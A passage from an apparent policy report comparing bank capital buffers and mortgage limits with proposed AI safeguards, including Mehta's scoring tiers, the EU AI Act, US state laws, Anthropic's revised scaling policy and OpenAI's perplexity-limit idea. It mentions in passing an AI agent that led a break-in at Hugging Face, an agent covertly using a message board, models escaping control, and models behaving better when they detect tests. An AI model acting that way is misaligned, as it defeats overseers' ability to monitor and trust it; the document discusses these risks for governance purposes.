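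Economists often shorten the rule to "one tool per goal", but the arithmetic doesn't require each tool to serve a single goal. In the example, both tools serve both goals. Stein (2013) makes the same point in *Overheating in Credit Markets*, a speech he gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve.

In *How Should Central Banks Respond to Asset-Price Bubbles?*, Mishkin cites Tinbergen as an objection to leaning with the policy rate, since one tool would have to stabilise both the economy and the financial system. The Swiss National Bank separates the two tasks. Its vice chairman, Antoine Martin, explains in the speech *Monetary policy and financial stability at the SNB* (2026) that the bank does not lean against the wind, which makes separate tools for financial stability more important.

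### The main tools

A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders. A bank with loans worth 100 and debts of 95 has capital of 5. If it loses 6 on its loans, it can't repay everyone it owes, but with capital of 10 it could. Regulators usually measure capital against risk-weighted assets, in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. If mortgages have a weight of 35 percent and business loans 100 percent, a bank with €60 billion of mortgages and €40 billion of business loans has risk-weighted assets of €61 billion.

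A loan-to-value limit caps a mortgage at a certain share of the home's price. Under an 80 percent limit, someone buying a €300,000 house needs €60,000 of their own. The price can then fall by a fifth before the house is worth less than the loan.

The largest banks must hold extra capital because their failure would do the most damage. In June 2011, Mishkin complained that Basel III, the international agreement on bank rules reached the year before, had no such requirement. The Basel Committee, the group of regulators that wrote the agreement, added one later that year.

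In a stress test, regulators estimate how much each bank would lose in an imaginary recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The United States tested its 19 largest banks in early 2009 and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Investors believed the results, which helped end the panic. But a stress test can miss a danger. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test of July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

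Large banks must also plan for their own orderly failure, so that a government can close or sell them without a panic or a taxpayer rescue. Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank collapsed in March 2023, the authorities arranged a state-supported takeover by UBS instead. The Swiss government is still filling gaps that the collapse revealed. According to the Swiss National Bank (2026), rules proposed in August would require banks to prepare enough collateral to borrow from central banks in an emergency.

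### How the countercyclical buffer works

A fixed capital requirement can make a slump worse. Take a bank with loans of 100, capital of 8 and a requirement of 8 percent. If it loses 2, its capital falls to 6, which supports loans of only 75. Unless it can raise new capital, it has to cut its lending by almost a quarter, just when borrowers most need credit. If the regulator lowers the requirement to 6 percent, the bank doesn't have to cut its lending.

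The countercyclical capital buffer puts this idea into practice. Banks build up extra capital while credit is booming, and the regulator lets them use it when the boom ends. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) ties the size of the buffer to the credit-to-GDP gap, the distance between a country's debt ratio and its long-run trend. The buffer is zero while the gap is 2 percentage points or less and reaches 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets when the gap is 10 points or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

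buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

| Credit-to-GDP gap (points) | Buffer (percent of risk-weighted assets) |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 |
| 4 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.875 |
| 10 or more | 2.5 |

At a gap of 6, the bank with €61 billion of risk-weighted assets would need about €760 million of extra capital. If it fell short, it could keep operating, but the regulator would restrict its dividends and other payouts. A bank that lends in several countries uses the average of their buffers, weighted by its lending in each. If 60 percent of its lending is in a country with a 2 percent buffer and the rest is in a country with none, its buffer is 1.2 percent.

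Regulators give banks up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect at once. The delay matters less because warning signs such as the business red zone often appear years before a crisis.

Central bankers call the system "guided discretion". Regulators must calculate and publish the formula's result, but they can depart from it based on other evidence if they explain their decision. One reason for this freedom is that the gap can rise because GDP falls. Suppose debt is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 148 percent, so the gap is 2 points and the buffer is zero. If GDP then falls by 5 percent and the trend doesn't change, debt rises to 158 percent of GDP. The formula now gives a buffer of almost 2.5 percent, although nobody has borrowed more. A regulator who followed it would tighten the rules in a recession. Germany avoids this by keeping the previous quarter's figure whenever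 inflation-adjusted GDP is falling, as the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* explains.

The formula is also a poor guide to when regulators should release the buffer, because lending often keeps growing after trouble starts. The Basel Committee found that house and share prices tend to fall back towards their trend well before a crisis, so a regulator who relied on them instead would release the buffer too soon.

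The Committee's main aim for the buffer is to keep banks lending through a crisis. It also expects the buffer to make credit slightly more expensive during a boom, but calls this "a positive side benefit". The buffer therefore partly prepares for cleaning up after a crisis. Under the threshold rule, this doesn't change the buffer's value, because halving the loss from a disaster is worth as much as halving the chance of one.

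A capital buffer is also useful when it is small, because each extra euro of capital absorbs another euro of losses, whether or not it slows the boom. By contrast, Bernanke doubted that a small interest rate rise would affect a bubble.

### What bank capital achieves

The longest record of bank capital suggests that capital limits the damage from crises but does not prevent them. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) compiles bank balance sheets from 17 countries between 1870 and 2013 and examines whether countries with more bank capital had fewer crises. Capital, measured as a share of total assets without risk weights, fell on average from about 30 percent in 1870 to less than 10 percent after the Second World War.

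Higher bank capital did not go with a lower risk of a crisis. If anything, the risk was slightly higher, probably because investors and regulators demand more capital from banks that take more risk, which could hide a protective effect. In 1929, American banks had capital equal to 13 percent of their assets, more than most banks have had since the Second World War, and thousands of them failed over the next few years.

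However, recovery was much faster where banks had more capital. Five years after the start of a recession caused by a financial crisis, GDP per person was about 5 percentage points higher in countries whose bank capital had been above its historical average than in those where it had been below. Countries with cautious banks may also have had other advantages, so capital may not account for the whole difference. But the result makes sense, because a bank with spare capital doesn't have to cut its lending after a loss.

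The collapse of Credit Suisse shows why capital is not enough to prevent a crisis. At the end of 2022 the bank reported capital of about 14 percent of its risk-weighted assets, well above its requirement. Customers withdrew their money anyway because they had lost confidence after years of scandals and losses. Jordà and colleagues found that heavy reliance on funding other than deposits was a better warning sign than low capital, although fast credit growth was better still.

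These results concern the capital ratios banks have actually had. Jordà and colleagues cite a study by Jihad Dagher and co-authors, who estimated that capital of 15 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets would have covered banks' losses in past crises. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig want banks to hold far more capital than Basel III requires, and argue that this would cost society little. Banks reply that it would make loans scarcer.

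### Spain's provisions and the releases of 2020

Spain tried a forerunner of the countercyclical buffer in 2000. Under its system of "dynamic provisioning", banks had to set money aside in good years for losses that had not yet appeared. If loan losses average 1 percent a year over the cycle, a bank that loses 0.3 percent in a good year puts the other 0.7 percent into a reserve. If it loses 2 percent in a bad year, it takes 1 percent out.

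The economists Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena, José-Luis Peydró and Jesús Saurina studied the rules' effects in a 2017 article. The rules affected some banks more than others, depending on the kinds of loans they made. Many Spanish firms borrowed from several banks, so the researchers could compare how different banks treated the same firm. This comparison rules out the explanation that better-protected banks had healthier customers.

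During the boom, banks that had to set aside larger reserves cut their lending, but this did little to restrain the boom because firms could usually borrow from other banks instead. The reserves helped a great deal with the clean-up. Once the crisis came, firms whose banks had reserves one percentage point larger got about 9 percentage points more credit, had employment about 6 points higher, and were one point more likely to survive.

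Spain's housing bubble still grew into one of the worst in Europe, and in 2012 the government needed about €41 billion from its European partners to rescue its banks. The reserves were too small for losses on that scale. The study shows that firms did better when their banks had larger reserves, but not how large the reserves needed to be to avoid the need for a rescue.

Covid-19 was the first big test of the countercyclical buffer. On 11 March 2020 the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero, and estimated that this would let banks lend up to £190 billion more to businesses. Switzerland switched off its buffer on home loans that month and reinstated it in January 2022. According to the Swiss National Bank's *Basel III countercyclical capital buffer* (2026), the Swiss buffer is now 2.5 percent.

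Governments were guaranteeing business loans at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much these cuts helped. There is clearer evidence on the buffers that regulators did not release. Banks may draw on these if they accept limits on dividends. Cyril Couaillier and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that euro-area banks with little capital above the required buffers lent less to the same firms than other banks did. Some of those firms could not find other lenders and cut jobs. A buffer does little good in a crisis if the bank is afraid to use it, so the regulator's power to release a buffer matters as well as the buffer's size.

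Many countries had almost no countercyclical buffer to release. In 2018, eight years after the Basel guidance, only eleven EU members applied the buffer, according to *EU countries accelerate countercyclical buffer increases*.

### Limits on mortgages

Loan-to-value limits target the loop between lending and house prices but only weaken it. If the price of a house rises by 10 percent, an 80 percent limit lets the buyer borrow 10 percent more. A limit on loan payments as a share of the borrower's income does not loosen when house prices rise.

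This may explain a finding by Kenneth Kuttner and Ilhyock Shim, who studied housing policies in 57 economies over about three decades. When a government tightened its limit on payments relative to income, growth in housing credit typically fell by 4 to 7 percentage points over the next year. Loan-to-value limits also seemed to slow lending, but they did not find this effect with every method. Only changes in housing taxes had a clear effect on house prices.

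Loan-to-value limits can also reduce economic output. Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Shim estimated this effect in a 2019 article. Governments often tighten the limits when the economy is strong, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore read officials' stated reasons for each change and excluded changes meant to manage output or inflation. They found that lowering the maximum loan by 10 percent of the home's value reduced output by 1.1 percent over four years, about the same effect as raising the policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

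Lowering the loan-to-value limit from 90 to 80 percent doubles the deposit a buyer needs, so it changes mortgage lending substantially at a modest economic cost. A quarter-point rise in interest rates would affect mortgages much less. The comparison favours the targeted tool but is not conclusive, because the study did not measure how many crises the limits prevent.

Targeted tools also affect some borrowers more than others. In 2015, Ireland limited mortgages relative to both house prices and incomes. Viral Acharya and colleagues found that banks then lent less to lower-income borrowers and in the cities, where prices were rising fastest, and more to higher-income borrowers and in rural areas. House prices grew more slowly in the overheated areas, as the central bank had intended. But the most affected banks also took more risk in business loans and securities.

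### A buffer for normal times

A growing number of countries ask banks to build a buffer before a boom begins. They set a "positive neutral" rate, which applies when risks are neither low nor high, and raise it if a boom develops. The regulator can then release the buffer after any large shock, including one that has nothing to do with lending and that credit statistics could not have predicted. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) gives the pandemic as an example, and notes that the Bank of England had also released its buffer after Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union.

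By November 2024, 17 countries and territories had adopted such a rate or were introducing one. The last of their target dates was 1 October 2026.

| Neutral rate | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| 2% | Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 1% | Australia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa, Spain |
| 0.5% | Greece |

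Denmark and Norway have no official neutral rate but also build the buffer early. The Philippine central bank adopted this approach in May 2026, when it approved its *Framework for the Operationalization of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2026). Hong Kong had to change its law first, because the old version allowed a buffer only when credit was growing too fast.

Regulators base the rate mainly on past losses and stress tests. The Dutch central bank, for example, started from the roughly €12 billion that Dutch banks lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016. It also wanted a buffer large enough to release in stages.

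This approach relies less on warning signs. If regulators miss a boom, banks still have some extra capital when it ends, and if the alarm is false, the regulator has less to reverse. But banks must hold the capital every year, including the many years when nothing goes wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a permanent buffer reduces lending, on which Admati and Hellwig disagree with the banks.

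Regulators still need warning signs to decide when the neutral rate is too low. The Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. That is about twice its current neutral rate and more than the formula's maximum. In June 2026 the Czech central bank raised its buffer by a quarter of a percentage point because of strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices, RTTNews reported in *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*.

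### Hesitation and lobbying

Regulators are often slow to act in good times, even when they have the right tool. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) calls this "inaction bias". A new limit burdens banks and home buyers at once, while its benefit is avoiding a crisis that might never have happened anyway. Radović and Fabris note that governments tend to prefer immediate growth. GlobalCapital's *ECB bemoans states' missing capital buffers* reports that a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board criticised governments for failing to introduce the countercyclical buffer during an upswing.

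The Basel Committee thinks narrower tools help because regulators find it easier to act against one overheated market than against all lending. A positive neutral rate for the countercyclical capital buffer also helps, because banks then build the buffer unless regulators decide otherwise.

Regulators can also be slow to remove a precaution. Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026), a summary of a seminar for the financial industry and its regulators, records a complaint that some measures against commercial property risks remain in place for no clear reason. A regulator replied that parts of Scandinavia and Germany had still not dealt with those risks. Both could be right about different countries, but regulators have to lower a buffer for it to support lending in a crisis.

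Banks also lobby against the rules, especially in a boom, as Mishkin warned. He pointed to press reports that complaints from Germany's regional public banks, the Landesbanken, had substantially weakened the capital standards in Basel III. Banks also won a long delay before the rules took full effect.

The argument over UBS shows that lobbying also continues after a crisis. In April 2026 the Swiss government proposed requiring banks to fully back their foreign subsidiaries with capital (Swiss National Bank, 2026). The change would add billions of dollars to UBS's capital requirements. Bloomberg (2026) quoted the Swiss National Bank's Martin as saying that "banks tend to paint a grim picture". By August, lawmakers were discussing a weaker version, according to Bloomberg's *UBS ‘Hard Capital’ Plan Restated by SNB’s Martin Before Vote*.

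The Swiss Bankers Association's *SNB confirms the resilience of Swiss banks* argues that banks' good stress-test results remove the case for higher capital. That is a fair point if the tests cover the right dangers. But Credit Suisse also looked well capitalised shortly before it collapsed, so a good result is weak evidence that a bank is safe from a run.

### Gaming and leakage

Risk weights let banks reduce their capital requirements without reducing their risk. Large banks can use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and a lower estimate lets them hold less capital. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that began using such models from 2007 onward. The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than other loans, although their risk weights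 were lower. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk.

Regulators responded by adding a cruder rule, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk weights. The new rule is harder to game, but it treats a safe loan and a risky one alike, so a bank close to the limit has a reason to choose the risky one.

Lending can also move to firms outside the rules. Before the financial crisis, British regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank they supervised, but not for the British branches of foreign banks. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek found that when regulators raised these requirements, the supervised banks lent less, and the foreign branches offset about a third of the drop. Basel III now requires countries to apply one another's countercyclical buffers, up to 2.5 percent, which closes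 this gap for foreign banks but not for nonbank lenders.

When American regulators discouraged banks from making risky loans to heavily indebted companies in 2013, other lenders took over some of the business. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that these lenders also borrowed more from banks, so part of the risk may have returned to the banks indirectly.

A leak of one third can change a decision. In the earlier example, a precaution that removed half the danger was worth using if the chance of disaster was above 10 percent. If a third of that benefit leaks away, the precaution removes only a third of the danger, and the threshold rises to 15 percent. The chance of disaster was 14 percent, so with the leak the government should wait.

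### Stein's case for the blunt tool

In a 2013 speech, Jeremy Stein made the best argument for keeping the policy rate in reserve. He accepted that it is a blunt tool and that targeted ones are often better. But he thought people who invest other people's money will always look for risks that the rules don't measure. For example, a fund manager whose pay depends on beating the share market can hold the same shares as everyone else and secretly sell insurance against a crash, which earns a little extra every year until a crash comes.

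New rules can create new ways of doing this. Stein gave the example of an insurer that must provide government bonds as security for a trade but owns only risky corporate bonds. It can borrow government bonds from a dealer, with its corporate bonds as security. The trade now meets the rule, but if the corporate bonds lose value, the insurer must scale back its trade, just as it would have without the rule.

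A higher policy rate affects all these activities because it raises the cost of borrowing for everyone. As Stein put it, monetary policy "gets in all of the cracks". The central bank can also raise the rate quickly, whereas regulators may have to negotiate with several other agencies before they act. Regulators may also have no authority over the firms taking the risk.

One of Stein's examples supports both sides. He warned that banks were buying longer-term bonds to earn more interest, and that capital rules did not explicitly cover the risk of rising rates. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its long-term bonds and depositors fled. This was the kind of gap in the rules that Stein feared, but increases in the policy rate, made to fight inflation, exposed the weakness and brought down the bank.

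Stein's argument suits the early part of a boom better, since a late rate rise may set off the crisis. For the same reason, leakage is a stronger argument for extending the rules to other lenders than for raising rates late. In Britain, foreign branches replaced only a third of the lost lending, so most of the targeted tool's effect remained.

Stein also warned that waiting for "decisive proof" of overheating may amount to deciding not to act. A neutral buffer partly solves that problem, because banks already hold it while regulators still debate the evidence.

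## Buffers, tiers and triggers for AI compared with bans

The argument's fifth premise is that targeted tools lean against risk at lower cost than blunt ones. For AI, the targeted tools are safeguards tied to what a particular model can do, and the blunt ones are caps on computing power, pauses and bans. Economists had decades of capital ratios and mortgage limits to study, but the targeted tools for AI are so new that the evidence consists mostly of one detailed design, a few recent laws, and company promises that have already changed.

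### Mehta's early-warning system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the fullest attempt to adapt the Basel III bank rules to AI. It is a proposal with no experiments. Mehta starts from the premise that companies and regulators check AI models one at a time, as supervisors once checked banks, and can miss a danger that builds up across several labs. For example, a trick that defeats one lab's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any lab has finished its own review.

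The system covers models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least regulated. The break-in at Hugging Face supports including them, since the model that led the attack was a research prototype.

In the reporting layer, a lab's own testers, contractors, independent researchers or government evaluators send a standard report to a government coordinator. The report may concern a dangerous ability, signs that a model is escaping control, a security breach, or training that failed to give the model the intended goals. The coordinator ranks the report by severity, checks whether other labs have the same problem, and passes it to one of four expert groups. Each group has plans written in advance, such as cutting a system off from the network or alerting the National Security Council.

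Mehta complains that discovering a risk often doesn't lead anyone to act on it. OpenAI had this problem in May 2026, when one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A duty to report would have sent that warning outside the company. It would have helped less with the June alert, which staff judged harmless.

Mehta proposes that in the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate them. Neither can legally require reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

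### Three scores for a model

The other layer sets safeguards according to three scores. The first estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, measured in arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it can affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry so far. Mehta compares the result to a bank's risk-weighted assets.

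Another score measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave:

weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

An hour of testing counts for less if the tester works for the lab or cannot see inside the model. Finally, a robustness score from 0 to 1 measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and limits its use of tools under pressure from testers.

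Mehta gives the example of an imaginary research agent that about 400 of a lab's researchers use. The lab trained it with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, and multiplying the three figures gives a compute-at-risk of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the lab has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so its true autonomy and reach could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The coordinator uses these upper values, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵. The agent therefore falls into the strictest tier, which begins at 5 × 10²⁵, only because the lab did not disclose all of its tools.

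An agent in that tier needs at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing. The table shows how 1,680 real hours shrink to 588.

| Tester | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The agent's robustness score is 0.62, also below the required 0.75. The lab must therefore block most of the agent's outgoing network traffic, stop it from writing to software that other systems use, and give it no new users or tools until outsiders have evaluated it.

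The weights give the lab a good reason to let outsiders test its model. Its own team would have to work about 1,370 more hours to make up the missing 412 weighted hours, while government testers with full access would need only 412. All the weights and thresholds are illustrative, though, and nobody has shown that a model tested for 1,000 weighted hours is safer than one tested for 588.

The relative scores for autonomy and reach are a more serious weakness. If a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the imaginary agent's autonomy score halves. Its compute-at-risk then falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵ even on the cautious estimate, and it drops out of the strictest tier even though it is just as dangerous as before.

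### The surge index and the other bank parallels

Mehta also wants industry-wide safeguards to tighten when AI is advancing unusually fast. The trigger is a Capability Surge Index, which is the equivalent of the credit-to-GDP gap in bank regulation. It measures how fast the leading labs' combined compute-at-risk has risen over weeks to a few quarters, how quickly models are improving on standard tests, and whether any have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. As with the bank buffer, officials would not have to follow the index but would have to explain their decision publicly.

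The surge index uses a score that always gives the most autonomous model a 1, so the index mostly misses growth in autonomy at the frontier and records growth in computing power instead. The additional test results would have to make up for this. Also, the credit-to-GDP gap is used because it rose before real crises, and no one can check the surge index in that way.

When a boom ends in a crisis, a bank uses up capital, so regulators lower the buffer it must hold, but a lab does not use up its security or monitoring in a disaster and would need more of both afterwards. Mehta would relax the safeguards when progress slows, partly because rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. But a dangerous model remains dangerous when progress slows, so regulators should relax only the extra precautions against racing, such as limits on how fast a lab expands a model's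 use.

The table shows Mehta's six parallels and what already exists.

| Bank rule | AI counterpart | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Capital based on risk | Safeguards based on the three scores | Nothing similar |
| Stricter rules for the largest banks | A top tier for the most important labs | The EU's systemic-risk tier |
| Countercyclical buffer | Safeguards that tighten during surges | Nothing |
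| Public disclosure | Reports on computing power, tests and incidents | Some EU duties, and system cards |
| Plans for a bank's orderly failure | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Parts of company frameworks |
| Expert staff at the central bank | A government unit of AI specialists | Institutes in Britain, the US and the EU |

Mehta expects labs to game the scores, as banks gamed their risk weights. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that uses its own models must count at least 72.5 percent of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method would give. For AI, Mehta would have labs publish both their own score and a standard one, so auditors could see the difference. This should help with the autonomy and reach scores, where two trained people can follow the same written rules. It would help less with the robustness score if models behave better when they detect a test.

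### The European tier

The European Union's AI Act already has a tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain that a model is presumed to belong in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

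That makes the Act the strongest targeted tool now in force, but its threshold relies on a crude measure, the computing power used in training. Hacker and colleagues note that developers can now improve models without using much more computing power in initial training. The threshold may therefore include large models that few people depend on and miss smaller ones that run critical infrastructure. Bank regulators have made a similar mistake. Silicon Valley Bank was below the size that brought the strictest American supervision, as INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* notes, but its failure still threatened other banks.

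The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't belong in the tier. Computing power works reasonably well as a first filter because a developer knows the figure before training begins, while capabilities can't be tested until the model exists.

Hacker and colleagues object more broadly that the Act bases systemic risk on the abilities of single models. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread from one institution to another. Several AI systems with the same flaw could fail together even if none was especially capable. Mehta's coordinator would fill this gap by comparing reports from different labs.

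The Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market. According to Mehta, tools that a lab builds only for its own use are largely outside any formal regime.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

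California's law doesn't specify what the safeguards must be or let the state block a model. It mainly makes a company's own promises legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. However, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million fine is also at most 0.2 percent of revenue for any company large enough to face the heaviest duties.

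New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks, will oversee it.

Both are the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues recommend. They should cost little and produce evidence, but they counter a danger only if somebody acts on what the companies report.

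### If-then commitments at Anthropic

A company's safety framework is meant to prompt action through if-then commitments, which require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These commitments are triggers fixed in advance, which makes them a possible remedy for the inaction that bank regulators complain of. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

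Mehta writes that Anthropic replaced its pause commitments in February 2026 with roadmaps and risk reports, and the policy largely confirms this. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". The new roadmap contains safety goals that are "not hard commitments". The risk reports, due every three to six months, must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

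Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot. Neither promise applies when several labs are closely matched and one of them is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous.

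Anthropic says it made the change because, if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a real problem, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, but also admits that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close outside observers think the company broke its word.

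The timing strengthens the case for an outside rule. Anthropic said in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Yet two weeks earlier, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log, it had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds for automating AI research. This doesn't prove that the company changed the rule to avoid obeying it, but an AI company can rewrite its own rule when compliance becomes difficult, which a bank cannot do with its capital requirement.

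Anthropic has since softened the change. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. It says in a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that the promises don't cover. Anthropic may well pause, but outsiders can no longer predict which result would make it do so.

In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It began instead to require an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Central bankers depart from the credit-to-GDP formula for similar reasons, but they do not work for the banks they regulate, whereas Anthropic assesses its own models.

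### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If no company will stop alone, the companies could agree on a common limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each limit. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

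Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. For each small piece of a text, the model gives a probability to the piece that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 10 percent has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 20 percent, its loss falls to 1.61 and its perplexity to 5. Because perplexity falls as the model improves, a limit on capability would be a minimum permitted perplexity.

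Perplexity has an advantage over a computing threshold because it captures the gains developers keep making in training better models with the same computing power. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks it is inadequate alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the search for shared measures, then set out three drawbacks.

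Perplexity does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives two examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's index of general ability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

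Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

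Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. But pretraining has improved greatly since GPT-5.2, so the same limit would have stopped the models of late 2026.

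Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models with published weights to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier (the 95 percent interval was 35 to 75 percent). On that evidence, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies, and it might be too low for them, because a company that could not improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

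Halving the speed would still be useful if safety researchers made good use of the time. The larger problem is that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh for a week-old proposal from a company that published its own figures and, by its own account, paused its most advanced training in September at some cost. But the Basel Committee's formula specifies when a buffer starts, how fast it grows and where it stops, and OpenAI's proposal does not yet include any of those numbers.

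### The case for a ban

Those who want a ban think targeted rules will fail because companies will game the measures, rewrite their promises and move their efforts to whatever the rules leave out. Jeremy Stein made a similar argument for using the policy rate, which affects every borrower whether or not a regulator has noticed the risk. The nearest equivalent in AI is a cap on computing power, which every large model needs.

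In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public appeal for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a ban in their book of the same year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that developers cannot choose the goals of the systems they train, and that nobody would be able to correct a mistake with a superintelligence. If they are right, improving safeguards after each failure would not protect people from such a mistake.

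*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how a ban might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in training, tracks AI chips and verifies what their owners do with them. The coalition would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to check. People could still use today's safe AI applications.

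The research ban is the most intrusive part, but a cap on computing power would not stay effective for long without it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could train a model within the cap that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start.

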